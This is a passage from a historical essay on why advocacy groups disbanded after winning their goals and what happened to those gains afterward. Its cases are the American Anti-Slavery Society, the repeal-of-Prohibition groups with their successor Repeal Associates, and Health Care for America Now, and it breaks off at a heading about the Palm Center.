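American abolitionists took five years to agree that their work was done, whereas the leaders of the Anti-Corn Law League knew they had won when Parliament voted for their demand in 1846. In May 1865 William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society, which he had helped to found in 1833, because slavery was ending. Most members at the meeting thought that freed people would not be secure without the vote, and they kept the Society open until 1870. By then the Constitution barred the states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but by 1910 Southern states had taken the vote from almost all their Black citizens.

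### The May 1865 meeting

Garrison had edited The Liberator, a weekly abolitionist newspaper in Boston, since 1831. He kept control of the Society after it split around 1840 over women's participation and whether to enter politics. Wendell Phillips, a celebrated orator, was one of his closest allies. Phillips had helped pay for the newspaper, and Garrison had named a son after him. In 1865 the two men led opposite sides of the dispute over whether to close the Society.

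Some members had made up their minds well before the meeting. In March Henry Clarke Wright, a supporter of closure, asked Garrison to pass on his vote for it. Wright's letter admits to sadness but calls it fitting that the Society should die with slavery. In April the official notice of the meeting appeared, and in it Garrison, Phillips and Burleigh, in *Thirty-Second Meeting of AASS*, listed three positions:

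- Dissolve at once, because the states were almost certain to ratify the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.
- Dissolve once the government officially proclaimed ratification.
- Continue until Black Americans had secured all their civil rights.

The states did not complete ratification until 6 December, so Garrison was asking the Society to close seven months before slavery legally ended.

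The members met in New York on 9 and 10 May. Garrison agreed that abolitionists should work for Black suffrage but called it "an absurdity to maintain an anti-slavery society after slavery is dead". Phillips wanted the Society to continue until the freed people's liberty was "beyond peril". Oliver Johnson, who edited the Society's newspaper, the National Anti-Slavery Standard, had written to Garrison the week before, urging him to present closure as a better way of meeting the abolitionists' duties and to raise Black suffrage at a point that would give him the upper hand over Phillips. Both factions wanted the vote for Black men but disagreed about whether the Society had to stay open to win it.

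Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838 and become the country's best-known Black abolitionist, spoke on the second morning. His speech, *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth*, began with what the Society had previously counted as its work. In 1841 it had sent him to Rhode Island to fight a proposed state constitution because the document contained the word "white". In Massachusetts its members had petitioned to remove the same word from the marriage law. Douglass could not see why this had been anti-slavery work twenty years earlier and was not now. He also quoted Edmund Quincy, who now sided with Garrison, as once saying that Massachusetts was a slave state while the word "white" remained in its statutes.

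Douglass then described what a Southern legislature could do without breaking the Thirteenth Amendment. It could bar Black people from testifying in court, and a white man could then attack a Black family at home and go free if only Black people saw him. Illinois, Indiana and Ohio had barred Black testimony against white people, though Ohio had repealed its law in 1849. A legislature could also forbid Black people to own guns or gather in groups. Douglass said Southerners were loyal only while they saw 200,000 Black soldiers among them, and that their hostility would revive once the states recovered civil power. He concluded that "slavery is not abolished until the black man has the ballot".

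The members rejected Garrison's resolution by 118 votes to 48. In a letter he wrote that day, Garrison complained of a "querulous, fault-finding talk" by Charles Lenox Remond, a Black abolitionist who sided with Phillips. The nominating committee proposed Garrison for another year as president, to "tumultuous applause" according to The Liberator Files' *June 2, 1865*. He declined, and the members elected Phillips. Oliver Johnson gave up the editorship of the Standard and told Garrison that Phillips's conduct was disgraceful.

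In May 1865, 118 people voted against closing, but some of them may have held the middle position and only wanted to wait for ratification. If Garrison had proposed his resolution after the official proclamation in December, he might have won them over.

### Two readings of one founding document

Each faction could find support in the Society's 1833 constitution, excerpted in The Lost Museum Archive's *The Constitution of the American Anti-Slavery Society*. Article II gives the Society's object as "the entire abolition of slavery in the United States". Under Article III, the Society also aimed to "elevate the character and condition of the people of color" and to remove public prejudice, so that they might share equally with white people in "civil and religious privileges".

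Garrison could argue that only Article II used the word "object", and that the Society's name described its purpose to the public. Phillips could answer that Article IV required members to consent to the constitution's principles, which included Article III. On Phillips's reading, the members who stayed on in 1865 were finishing the job, while on Garrison's they were engaging in goal succession. Even Phillips had to stretch the text, because neither Article II nor Article III mentions the vote, which Americans of the time generally treated as a political right distinct from civil ones.

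Douglass argued, without relying on Article III, that the states could restore something close to slavery under another name if they kept power over people without votes. Slaveholders in Richmond had reasoned the same way, he said, when they debated arming slaves late in the war. They thought they could let Black men fight and still keep them down, as long as white Southerners held political power. Southern legislatures soon proved Douglass right that abolition alone was not secure. In late 1865 and 1866 they passed the Black Codes, laws that restricted freed people's work, movement and rights in court.

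### The end of The Liberator

Garrison could not close the Society by himself, but he did close his newspaper, *The Liberator*, publishing the last issue on 29 December 1865, eleven days after the government proclaimed the Thirteenth Amendment. He was sixty, worn out and just back from a six-week lecture tour, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Farewell to The Liberator* (2015). He set much of the last issue's type by hand, as he had in 1831, and advertised the printing equipment for sale on its last page.

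In The Liberator's *Valedictory*, Garrison repeated his critics' warnings that white Southerners were abusing the freed people and that the former rebel states might soon return to the Union free to do as they liked. He did not dispute the warnings, and he agreed that a great deal of work remained. He said he would take part in it, but he thought "other instrumentalities" could do it better, with more money and "millions instead of hundreds for allies". He alone would decide when to end the newspaper.

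William C. Nell, a Black printer in Boston and one of Garrison's firmest supporters, wrote a letter of thanks for the final issue of *The Liberator*. But Nell and many other readers believed that the fight for Black civil rights had only begun, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Farewell to The Liberator and Further Reading*. Garrison was relying on his new allies to stay interested, much as Evan Wolfson would in 2015.

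### Five more years under Phillips

The Society continued to hold annual meetings and publish the Standard, and it campaigned for Black men's right to vote. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, promised equal protection of the laws but did not guarantee the vote. In February 1869 Congress sent the states the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race, color or previous servitude. Douglass spoke at the Society's anniversary meeting that May, after a long absence from its list of regular speakers. At the same meeting, US senators Henry Wilson and William M. Stewart asked the audience to back the Society's campaign for ratification.

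Two senators evidently thought the Society was still useful. Its contribution to ratification is hard to judge, because Republicans controlled most of the legislatures that had to approve the amendment, and Congress required several Southern states to ratify it before they could be readmitted.

The executive committee decided that the amendment had made the Society obsolete and called a final meeting in New York for 9 April 1870. The members voted almost unanimously to disband, in such good spirits that the New York Herald compared the meeting to an Irish wake. Douglass, in *A Reform Absolutely Complete*, said that he seemed to be living in a new world. Black Americans could now testify in court, sit on juries, vote and hold any office up to the presidency. They had gained most of what he had said was missing in 1865.

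By his other test of 1865, the work was not complete. He had warned that South Carolina had ignored constitutional provisions before, and that white Southerners would behave only while soldiers were present. The political danger he described in 1870 was that Democrats would flatter Black voters into supporting them, though the Ku Klux Klan was already attacking those voters. Phillips had asked in 1865 for liberty "beyond peril", but five years later the members judged success by whether an amendment had passed, which was easier to verify.

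Accounts of the final meeting mention no recall clause, reserve fund or caretaker body. Douglass expected the Society's spirit to survive through "new instrumentalities", working first for American Indians and then for other causes, including women's rights. Garrison had used almost the same phrase in 1865, but this time hardly anyone objected.

### How the gains came undone

At first the federal government defended Black voters with more force than the Society could have supplied. Congress passed three Enforcement Acts in 1870 and 1871. According to W. W. Norton's textbook account, *The Overthrow of Reconstruction*, the acts made it a federal crime to deprive citizens of their civil and political rights and let the president use the army against terrorist societies. In 1871 President Grant sent federal marshals, with troops in some areas, to arrest hundreds of suspected Klansmen. Many Klan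 leaders fled the South, and the Klan collapsed after a series of trials.

Northern support for this policy did not last. Reports of corruption in the South's Republican governments helped the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 1874. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the last federal troops protecting those governments. According to a University of Chicago Press textbook, Black Southerners lost the support of white Northern Republicans just as the government gave up its formal efforts to remake the South. *Lasting Legacies*, from a Macmillan textbook, adds that economic hardship pushed Northern voters to abandon their allies in the South.

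Even then, Black men kept voting and holding office in substantial numbers through the 1880s. The heaviest losses came in the two decades after 1890, when Southern states introduced poll taxes, whites-only primaries, and literacy or property tests that officials enforced against Black citizens but not white ones. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's poll tax and literacy test in Williams v. Mississippi.

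The Fifteenth Amendment stayed in the Constitution, but after 1877 few officials were willing to enforce it. Congress did not restore strong federal protection for Black voters in the South until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, 95 years after the Society closed.

### What the abolitionists did next

The historian James McPherson studied whether abolitionists gave up after the Civil War. For *Many Abolitionists Fought on After the Civil War* (1968), he looked at about 125 white abolitionists and their descendants. He estimated that 55 to 60 percent of those still alive in 1877 opposed the withdrawal of troops, while 40 to 45 percent accepted or approved it. He called his conclusions tentative, and the sample left out Black abolitionists. For a later book, *The Abolitionist Legacy* (1975), he traced nearly 300 people and similarly concluded that many of them fought on long after the war.

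Some people who had agreed in 1865 that the Society should close later disagreed about Hayes's policy. Garrison condemned it until his death in 1879, and in one of his last letters to Phillips he called "the old anti-slavery issue" the most important one before the country. Oliver Johnson, who had helped Garrison make the case for closing, supported the policy, arguing that laws and bayonets could not remove prejudice.

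The abolitionists who accepted the withdrawal were also more influential, because several of them edited major magazines. Abolitionists had raised most of the money for The Nation, a weekly founded in 1865 to support Black rights, and Garrison had endorsed it as The Liberator's successor. Its editor, Edwin Godkin, was not an abolitionist, and by the early 1870s he was denouncing the Southern governments. In 1876 the magazine called Reconstruction an "insane task". Some founders withdrew their money in protest. Garrison complained of the magazine's contempt for Black people to his son Wendell Phillips Garrison, an editor there, who defended the magazine.

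Other abolitionists worked in education. Thousands of them, with their sons and daughters, went south to teach freed people, and missionary societies founded or supported colleges such as Fisk, Howard and Atlanta. Former abolitionists or their descendants ran Atlanta University until 1922. McPherson calls this work perhaps the movement's most lasting legacy. But colleges in the South depended on white toleration, and some of their teachers avoided speaking out against discrimination to protect the colleges. The colleges could train teachers and leaders, but they were badly placed to defend Black people's right to vote.

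### Whether a surviving Society could have stopped the reversal

Those who opposed the retreat in the 1870s lacked an organization. In 1874 Henry Wilson, who had addressed the Society as a senator in 1869 and was now vice president, told Garrison that he feared a counter-revolution and that the old abolitionists "must call the battle roll anew". The Society, which might have kept a list of them, had been closed for four years. Garrison addressed a reunion of abolitionists, and in 1875 Phillips went to a Boston meeting that other citizens had called to denounce the use of troops in Louisiana. When he spoke of his duty as an old abolitionist, part of the audience hissed. If the Society had stayed open and kept a weekly newspaper, it could have answered Godkin every week. Its best chance would have been before 1874, while Republicans still held both houses of Congress and the Enforcement Acts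 were working.

It is harder to see how the Society could have kept troops in the South after that. Protecting Black voters required marshals and soldiers, which only a government with Northern support could send. In June 1876 the New York Times wrote that Phillips and Garrison stood for ideas about the South that most Republicans had "outgrown". The Society had worked as a despised minority before the war, but that is poor evidence that it could have prevailed here, since ending slavery took a war. Its members would probably have quarreled over Hayes's policy too, if they had divided in roughly McPherson's proportions.

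Phillips died in 1884, so a Society fighting the new disfranchisement laws of the 1890s would also have needed younger leaders, and some obvious candidates saw no emergency. In 1888 Wendell Phillips Garrison wrote that Black Southerners could thank Hayes for their happiest years since emancipation. He changed his mind only in the 1890s, because of lynchings and the new laws.

The nearest thing to a revival of the Society came in 1909, when Garrison's grandson Oswald Garrison Villard drafted a call for a national conference on racial equality after a race riot in Springfield, Illinois. At least 15 of the call's 52 white signers were former abolitionists or their children. The conference led to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which absorbed an existing group of Black activists led by W. E. B. Du Bois. Villard and his colleagues planned to challenge discriminatory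 laws in court, organize political pressure and hold protest meetings. If the Society had survived, it could have started that work decades earlier. The work would probably still have been slow, since the NAACP and many others campaigned for more than fifty years before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act.

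## The campaign against Prohibition and the small office it left behind

The American Anti-Slavery Society left nobody to watch over the amendments it had campaigned for. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, the leading group campaigning to end the national ban on alcohol, closed the morning after its victory dinner in December 1933, but its leaders kept a small office in Washington called Repeal Associates. During the Second World War, that office was still following attempts to bring back Prohibition. It is a good example of a caretaker body, though poorly documented.

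### How the repeal groups won

The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in January 1920 and banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink nationwide. William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval captain, had founded the Association against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918 because he thought the states should decide such matters. According to the encyclopedia article *Association against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA)*, it was the first group of its kind outside the liquor trade. It claimed 750,000 members by 1926, but most observers still thought repeal was hopeless. *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979), the main history of the campaign, begins with a meeting in December 1927 at the Washington home of James Wadsworth, a former senator. Eighteen men attended, including Pierre du Pont, retired chairman of General Motors and of his family's chemical company. The Association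 reorganized the following year.

In 1929 Pauline Sabin founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, which eventually recruited more than a million women. Its size showed that politicians had been wrong to assume women would vote to keep Prohibition. The Depression then gave the campaign new arguments about jobs and tax revenue. At the 1932 Democratic convention the Association pressed for a promise of outright repeal and got it. After the Democrats won the election, Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment in February 1933.

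The repeal groups had insisted that specially elected state conventions, not state legislatures, ratify the amendment. Voters could then choose delegates on that one question. A third group, the Voluntary Committee of Lawyers, worked out the legal procedure so that the states could vote quickly. Nearly three-quarters of those who voted chose repeal, and the last of the required states ratified the amendment on 5 December 1933.

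Kyvig thinks repeal was probably possible only because the two parties took opposite sides on Prohibition in a Depression election. In his view, the groups gave voters an effective way to express their discontent but did not create it. The groups' leaders believed the public shared their ideas about limited federal government, and this mistake hurt them considerably later.

### Closing in December 1933

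The Voluntary Committee of Lawyers had stopped work more than a month before ratification. On 5 December its treasurer wrote a personal check for $6.66 to cover an overdraft and closed the books. That evening 170 directors of the Association met for dinner at the Waldorf Astoria in New York, gave Stayton a silver punch bowl and drank cocktails from it. The executive committee had meant to dissolve the Association at the end of the dinner, but several directors objected. Nobody objected when the board met the next morning, and the Association disbanded.

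The women's organization had agreed in September to disband once repeal was achieved. More than 300 members held a last dinner in Washington on 7 December. A committee then gave $30,000 of the leftover money to Barnard College for a graduate fellowship in political science and $5,000 to a New York boys' club for citizenship education, but set nothing aside to defend repeal.

The Association's leaders said much more about their victory than about why they were closing, apparently because they thought the reason was obvious. Jouett Shouse, the Association's president, spent part of a national radio address in November complaining that politicians were claiming the credit. Critics wanted the repeal groups to propose a system for regulating liquor, so Shouse did have to explain why the Association would not do that. He replied that the whole campaign had rested on letting each state decide for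 itself, and that other states' liquor laws were "none of my business". Joseph Choate of the lawyers' committee said conditions varied too much for any single system. Members could still help their own states. Pierre du Pont led the drafting of Delaware's liquor law and became the state's first liquor commissioner.

Only the Crusaders, the weakest of the main repeal groups, chose to continue. Time's *National Affairs* describes them campaigning after repeal for sound money and a balanced budget, a clear case of goal succession. They soon declined.

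### Repeal Associates

Stayton and his colleagues kept an office open mainly because they distrusted President Franklin Roosevelt. On 4 December, the day before ratification, he set up a federal agency to control the liquor business through permits and codes of fair competition. Shouse warned at the victory dinner that the codes could lead to corruption and federal "autocracy". Stayton said some directors wanted the group to "be held together for a time" because Roosevelt's emergency laws had raised constitutional doubts like those behind the repeal campaign.

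The new office was meant to advise the states on liquor control, which Kyvig calls its ostensible purpose, and to monitor a wide range of the administration's policies. In 1933 its founders were more worried about federal power than about a return of Prohibition. Their fear of the liquor agency proved exaggerated. Roosevelt put Choate in charge of it, Choate supervised the industry lightly, and the agency ended in 1935 after the Supreme Court struck down the law it was based on.

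Stayton, who was 72, directed the office. Pierre du Pont chaired its executive committee, and the other members were Stayton, Wadsworth, Robert Cassatt, Benedict Crowell, Grayson Murphy and Ralph Shaw. All seven had been leaders of the Association. No published account seems to name any other staff or the source of the office's money. The committee members could easily have paid for a small office, and du Pont is the most likely source, but this is a guess. His file on the Association, which runs to 1953 according to Gale's *Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (1920-53)*, might show who paid.

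Kyvig writes that Repeal Associates "did little besides publish a quarterly journal", though he credits it with keeping a core of like-minded people together for a while. The best evidence of its later work is a file of 50 items in the papers of John Raskob, a former Democratic Party chairman who had helped lead the repeal campaign. Hagley's *Repeal Associates, 1931-1945*, the library's catalogue entry, lists speeches by Stayton, and announcements and bulletins about lobbying against three kinds of proposal:

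- The Sheppard bill of 1942, on the sale of alcohol to soldiers and sailors.
- Plans for wartime Prohibition.
- Attempts to impose Prohibition in Washington, D.C.

The entry does not make clear whether the office did the lobbying itself or reported on what others were doing.

These proposals were attempts at reversal, and supporters of Prohibition had good reason to think a war might help them. During the First World War, before the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, Congress had banned liquor sales around army camps and the use of grain to make spirits. In September 1941 the Woman's Christian Temperance Union demanded that soldiers again have "the protection which they had in 1917", according to The Pittsburgh Press' *WCTU ask dry law for camps* (1941). The following year citizens petitioned Congress for the Sheppard bill, which the Congressional Record (1942) describes as a measure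 for "the common defense". Others asked Congress to stop distillers from using grain that people could eat, as in the previous war.

None of this required a constitutional amendment, because Congress governed the District of Columbia directly and could use its war powers to restrict alcohol elsewhere with an ordinary law. Repeal Associates was therefore watching for attacks that the Twenty-first Amendment did not prevent. Congress did not bring Prohibition back during the war, but there is no good evidence of how much the office's bulletins contributed to that.

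It is also unclear when the office closed, because nobody seems to have recorded the date or announced the closure. Stayton died in July 1942. The Hagley file runs to 1945, which suggests that Repeal Associates outlived him, but the file also begins in 1931, two years before the office existed, so its dates are only a rough guide.

### The American Liberty League

Some of the same leaders soon started a much larger organization. In March 1934 Robert Carpenter, a retired vice-president of the Du Pont company, complained to Raskob that government jobs were drawing away his workers, including the cook on his Florida houseboat. Raskob replied that business needed an organization to defend it, according to Rudolph's *The American Liberty League, 1934-1940* (1950). They and their allies announced the American Liberty League in August. It promised to defend the Constitution and property rights,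 and in practice it fought the New Deal, Roosevelt's program of economic relief and regulation.

The League was in effect the Association's successor. Shouse was its president, Stayton its secretary and Murphy its treasurer, and Wadsworth and Sabin sat on its executive committee. Stayton recruited from the membership lists of both the Association and the women's organization. Time's *Political Notes* lists gifts to the League of $5,000 each from Irénée and Lammot du Pont and from the heads of large companies. Rudolph calculates that the League spent more than a million dollars, and that members of the du Pont family gave over a third of the $483,000 it collected in 1935.

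Roosevelt had underestimated these people during the repeal campaign and did not want to do so again. His campaign manager hired a full-time publicist just to attack the League, which he called "the millionaire's union". Shouse had hoped for two to four million members, but membership peaked at about 150,000, although the League charged no dues. In 1936 the Republicans asked the League to keep its distance from their candidate. After Roosevelt won every state but two, the League cut its staff and stopped its regular press releases. In September 1940 the New York Times reported in a small item on page 20 that the League had closed its offices.

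The League failed even though it had the leaders, donors and lists of a campaign that had just won a national vote. Kyvig argues that many voters had used the repeal groups to get rid of Prohibition and never shared their views on federal power. In the Depression, those voters cared far more about economic relief. People on a campaign's list have agreed to one demand, which is weak evidence that they will support another.

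The League's silence after 1936 also suggests that a cause may not always need its usual defenders. In 1937 Roosevelt tried to add justices to the Supreme Court, the kind of change the League existed to oppose. The League said nothing, and Shouse later claimed the silence was deliberate, so that Roosevelt's supporters would feel free to object. Other opponents used many of the League's arguments, and the plan failed.

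### Why repeal lasted

Any thirteen states could have blocked an amendment to restore Prohibition, but the same rule had not saved the Eighteenth Amendment from repeal. Its main champion, the Anti-Saloon League, had stayed open after winning. In a review of two books on the period, the historian K. Austin Kerr contrasts the League's power between 1916 and 1919 with its helplessness against the Association after 1929. Groups that supported Prohibition lost members during the 1920s, and Kyvig suggests complacency, changing attitudes and misconduct by some leaders as causes. An organization that stays open can still lose what it won if public support declines.

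Repeal gave many people an interest in keeping it, a pattern Patashnik found in lasting reforms. The Distilled Spirits Institute, the industry's trade body, estimated that the alcohol business supported about 1.2 million jobs by 1940. The Institute had reason to exaggerate, but even half that many jobs would have created a powerful constituency. Governments short of money in the Depression also had reason to keep liquor legal, and by 1940 federal, state and local governments were collecting about $1 billion a year from the alcohol business in taxes and license fees.

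The industry could also defend itself. Brewers helped police bars to keep the disreputable old saloon from returning. The Distilled Spirits Institute published *Repeal Facts*, and Hagley's *Distilled Spirits Institute, Inc* lists copies from 1947 to about 1956, after the last trace of Repeal Associates.

Letting each state choose its own liquor laws removed much of the remaining anger over repeal. In 1936 eight states still banned liquor sales, and fifteen sold spirits through government stores, often because many of their voters had opposed repeal. By 1940 only Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma banned liquor. People who had lost the national vote could still win in their own state, as they did in North Carolina, where voters had rejected repeal. The United Dry Forces held a convention there six weeks after ratification, at which Doak (1934) described their successful campaign in *Why North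 Carolina Voted Dry*. Shouse's refusal to propose a national system therefore probably helped protect repeal, since opponents had no single federal policy to attack.

Repeal also went better than its opponents had predicted. Based on federal tax payments, drinking per person between 1936 and 1941 was an estimated 60 percent of the 1915 level. Most states either banned drinking on the premises where alcohol was sold or allowed it only with food.

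Repeal Associates had no part in creating these protections, and repeal would almost certainly have lasted without it. In the 1930s the group had little to defend against. The threat was more serious during the war, but distillers, brewers and tax officials had more at stake than Repeal Associates and far more influence in Congress. The office was probably still worth having, because it cost little and someone was still following the subject when supporters of Prohibition saw a new opening eight years after repeal.

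However, the office was poorly designed for an emergency. It depended heavily on one old man, and its founders gave it a partisan job as well as the defense of repeal. Five of its seven committee members also helped run or fund the Liberty League. If Congress had come close to restoring Prohibition in 1942, they would have had to appeal to a public that had heard Roosevelt's party call them selfish millionaires for years. The women's organization, whose million members might have been more persuasive, had disbanded and given its money away.

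## Health Care for America Now and the Palm Center: closures followed by attempts at reversal

Repeal Associates watched for a return of Prohibition that never came. Two more recent American organizations closed, and within about three years their opponents were in power and trying to undo what they had won. Health Care for America Now, a coalition that campaigned for the Affordable Care Act of 2010, closed at the end of 2013. In 2017 a bill to undo part of the law failed in the Senate by one vote. The Palm Center, a research institute that argued for letting gay and then transgender people serve openly in the military, closed in September 2022. President Trump banned transgender troops in January 2025, a week after returning to office.

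### A campaign for one law

Richard Kirsch, who had organized for health reform in New York since 1986, told allies in January 2007 that a Democratic president elected the next year would have a chance to pass a comprehensive law. Labor unions, community groups and the online activist group MoveOn agreed on a common policy before they began campaigning. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that had never worked on American health care, gave them a planning grant, and they wrote an 860-page plan. They launched the campaign in July 2008 with events in 53 cities, Kirsch said in *The group that got health reform passed is declaring victory*, a Washington Post interview he gave as the coalition closed.

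The coalition had raised more than $47 million by the time the law passed in March 2010, according to Soskis's *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*. Atlantic gave $26.5 million, or 56 percent. Member organizations gave about $9 million, the financier George Soros $5 million, and the California Endowment, a health foundation, $4 million. About half the money went to advertising. Kirsch wrote in The National Memo that almost all the rest went to contracts with community organizations in the states. Atlantic liked the contracts because the state groups would keep their new skills even if the bill failed.

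The coalition counted 873,000 phone calls from its supporters to members of Congress. Soskis interviewed 36 people about how much such efforts mattered. One coalition staff member was certain that the law could not have passed without this kind of outside pressure, but few of the others would say how much any single group had contributed.

### An extension, then closure

The organizers had planned to end the campaign once the law passed, but the steering committee decided to keep it open to, in Kirsch's words, "be sure what we've won really sticks". A smaller staff worked on rules to limit premium increases and pressed states to expand Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. They also campaigned for the law while the Supreme Court considered a challenge to it in 2012.

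The coalition had little money for this. Atlantic gave $500,000 for six months in 2010, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Protecting Health Care Reform Implementation*. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, puts the coalition's spending that year at $2.1 million, about a tenth of what it spent in each of the previous two years. Health Care for America Now later described the whole effort as a $60 million, five-year campaign. That would leave about $13 million for the years after 2010, unless the total includes its partners' own spending.

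Atlantic had also commissioned an evaluation of the campaign. Cramer and Novick's *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign* drew on interviews with nearly 70 people. In a passage quoted by InfluenceWatch, they reported that the coalition could no longer pay its state partners and that some people thought it should have had "a transition plan ready to implement". The coalition had written 860 pages of plans for its launch, but nobody seems to have planned for what would follow a win.

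Health Care for America Now closed on 31 December 2013, after its leaders had postponed the planned closure for almost four years. Kirsch told the Post that "the law is here to stay" and that other organizations would defend and improve it. He admitted in The National Memo that the timing might look odd, since the government was struggling to get the new insurance marketplaces working. But he expected each new enrollee to make repeal harder, which is close to Patashnik's explanation of why reforms last. Kirsch did not name the organizations that would defend the law, and neither his article nor the Post interview mentions anyone with the authority to reconvene the coalition.

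### The repeal votes of 2017

Donald Trump won the 2016 election after promising to repeal the law, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Their 52 Senate seats were too few to overcome a filibuster, so they used budget reconciliation, which allows a simple majority to change taxes and spending. Because Vice President Mike Pence could break a tie, they could lose two of their own senators and still pass a bill.

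| Date in 2017 | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | House | American Health Care Act, which replaced the law's subsidies and cut Medicaid | 217 | 213 |
| 25 July | Senate | Motion to open debate, with Pence breaking the tie | 51 | 50 |
| 25 July | Senate | Senate leaders' replacement bill, on a procedural vote that needed 60 | 43 | 57 |
| 26 July | Senate | Repeal of the main provisions after two years, with no replacement | 45 | 55 |
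| 28 July | Senate | "Skinny repeal", which mainly ended the requirement to buy insurance | 49 | 51 |

Republican senators Susan Collins of Maine, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and John McCain of Arizona joined every Democrat in opposing the last bill that came to a vote. In September Republican leaders dropped another bill, sponsored by Senators Lindsey Graham and Bill Cassidy, without a vote.

### Who organized the defense

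Community Catalyst, a health advocacy group that had worked on the law since before it passed, began defending it the morning after the election. It called a small group of national organizations, most of which had helped put the law into practice, and together they formed a coalition called Protect Our Care. Seventeen groups, including the civil rights organization NAACP, the Service Employees International Union and Families USA, a consumer health group, signed the launch statement, which the National Health Law Program published as *National Groups Call on Congress to "Protect Our Care"*. The groups named Leslie Dach, a former Walmart executive who had advised the Obama administration's health secretary, as campaign director. By 9 December, a month after the election, the Associated Press had reported the launch in an article that PBS carried.

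The new coalition could start quickly because Community Catalyst already had a network of more than 150 organizations in over 40 states. Since 2011 it had raised money for state groups through a fund for implementing the law, whose donors included Atlantic. According to Community Catalyst's *The 2017 Fight to Defend Health Care* (2018), the organization gave $4.5 million to groups in 29 states in 2017 and spent $1.58 million on advertising. It concentrated on states with Republican senators who might change their minds, and placed trained organizers with groups in Maine, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Tennessee.

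Community Catalyst claims a good deal of credit in that report. It attributes Murkowski's vote partly to a campaign that had expanded Medicaid in Alaska, and says that Arizona's governor relied on a report by one of its partners when he opposed the skinny bill in talks with McCain. Community Catalyst's own report served partly to thank funders, and senators had many other reasons for their votes. Still, people who had gained coverage since 2014 plausibly made the law harder to repeal, and winning them that coverage required someone to keep working in the states after Health Care for America Now closed.

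Health Care for America Now also came back. Kirsch wrote in *The time is now* (2017), a blog post for NCRP, which monitors foundations, that the old network reassembled "on four days' notice" and held 36 events in 19 states within ten days. Most took place on 20 December, six weeks after the election, so the four days must count from a decision to restart made in December. MoveOn members organized another 44 events. By February 2017 two former senior staff, Ethan Rome and Margarida Jorge, were calling themselves co-directors, and in April they attacked the House bill in the group's *Latest Republican Repeal Bill Would Decimate American Health Care* (2017). The revived group was a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit that houses liberal campaigns, so its leaders did not need to set up a new legal entity.

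Health Care for America Now reassembled successfully even though it had no formal provision for doing so. Kirsch explained that almost all the coalition's state members worked on several issues, so they had stayed open and kept their contacts with local reporters and officials. The former staff were also willing to return, but most had other jobs. In February, with Congress already working on repeal, Kirsch was still asking foundations for money. Atlantic, which had paid for more than half of the original campaign, was spending its last funds before closing.

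### What the revived coalition added

The people defending the law in 2017 needed little of what was lost when the coalition closed. Protect Our Care had money, a director and state partners before the revived coalition held its first events. The three Republicans who stopped the skinny bill came from Maine, Alaska and Arizona. Of those states, only Maine is among the 19 where Health Care for America Now lists its partners as active that December. Community Catalyst was working in all three.

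The coalition did add protesters, helping to organize a rally at the Capitol in July 2017 that ended with police arresting 155 people in and around lawmakers' offices. Many others were demonstrating too. More than 40 rallies took place on one Sunday in January, including one with Senator Bernie Sanders that drew over 6,000 people, according to KFF Health News' *We Are Not Going Back*. Doctors, hospital associations and patients' groups also opposed repeal. Since one vote decided the outcome, any of these efforts may have mattered, but the coalition's was a small part of the total.

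Keeping the coalition open from 2014 to 2016 at its 2010 level of spending would have cost about $6 million. That money would probably have gone to much the same state groups that Community Catalyst was already paying. The closure did little harm because a well-funded ally had taken on the work. Kirsch had correctly expected other organizations to defend the law, although he was mistaken in thinking the law was safe.

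### What the law has lost since

In October 2017 the Trump administration stopped reimbursing insurers for discounts that the Affordable Care Act required them to give poorer customers. In December Congress passed a tax law that cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero from 2019. Collins and Murkowski voted for the tax law, which achieved the main aim of the skinny bill. Protect Our Care (2017) warned that it would throw 13 million people off health insurance. The marketplaces survived without the penalty, but the change gave Texas and other states a new argument that the whole Affordable Care Act was unconstitutional. The administration sided with them, so California and other Democratic-led states defended the act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

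In 2019 Congress also repealed the "Cadillac tax" on expensive employer health plans, before it had taken effect. Economists liked the tax because it would restrain costs, but unions, which had helped found Health Care for America Now, disliked it, and Kirsch sympathized with them. A campaign's members may not want to defend everything they won, and the coalition would probably not have fought for this tax even if it had stayed open.

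The largest losses came in 2025, even though Protect Our Care had never closed. Its *Medicaid Defense Campaign Update* describes a lobbying and advertising campaign against proposed Medicaid cuts of at least $880 billion over ten years. The group says it saved Medicaid the same amount in 2017. This time Congress passed cuts of roughly that size and required many adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion to work or study. Three Republican senators voted against the bill, as three had in 2017, but Republicans now held 53 seats instead of 52, which left a tie that the vice president could break.

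The larger insurance subsidies that Congress added to the law in 2021 then expired at the end of 2025. Congress had extended them once, but opponents did not need a vote to end them because they were temporary. Senate Democrats held up government funding for 43 days that autumn, largely to get the subsidies extended again, but failed.

In 2026 about 1.2 million fewer people signed up for marketplace insurance than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026). Enrollment early in the year was 19.2 million, down by about 3 million, probably because some people signed up but did not pay. The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026) gives an average premium increase of 42 percent between 2025 and 2027 for the mid-tier plans that set the subsidies. From 2027 many immigrants who live in the country legally, including refugees, will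 lose their subsidies. Some states are trying to offset the higher premiums, according to KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026). The marketplaces, the basic subsidies, the Medicaid expansion and the ban on charging sick people more remain in the law.

### The Palm Center closes

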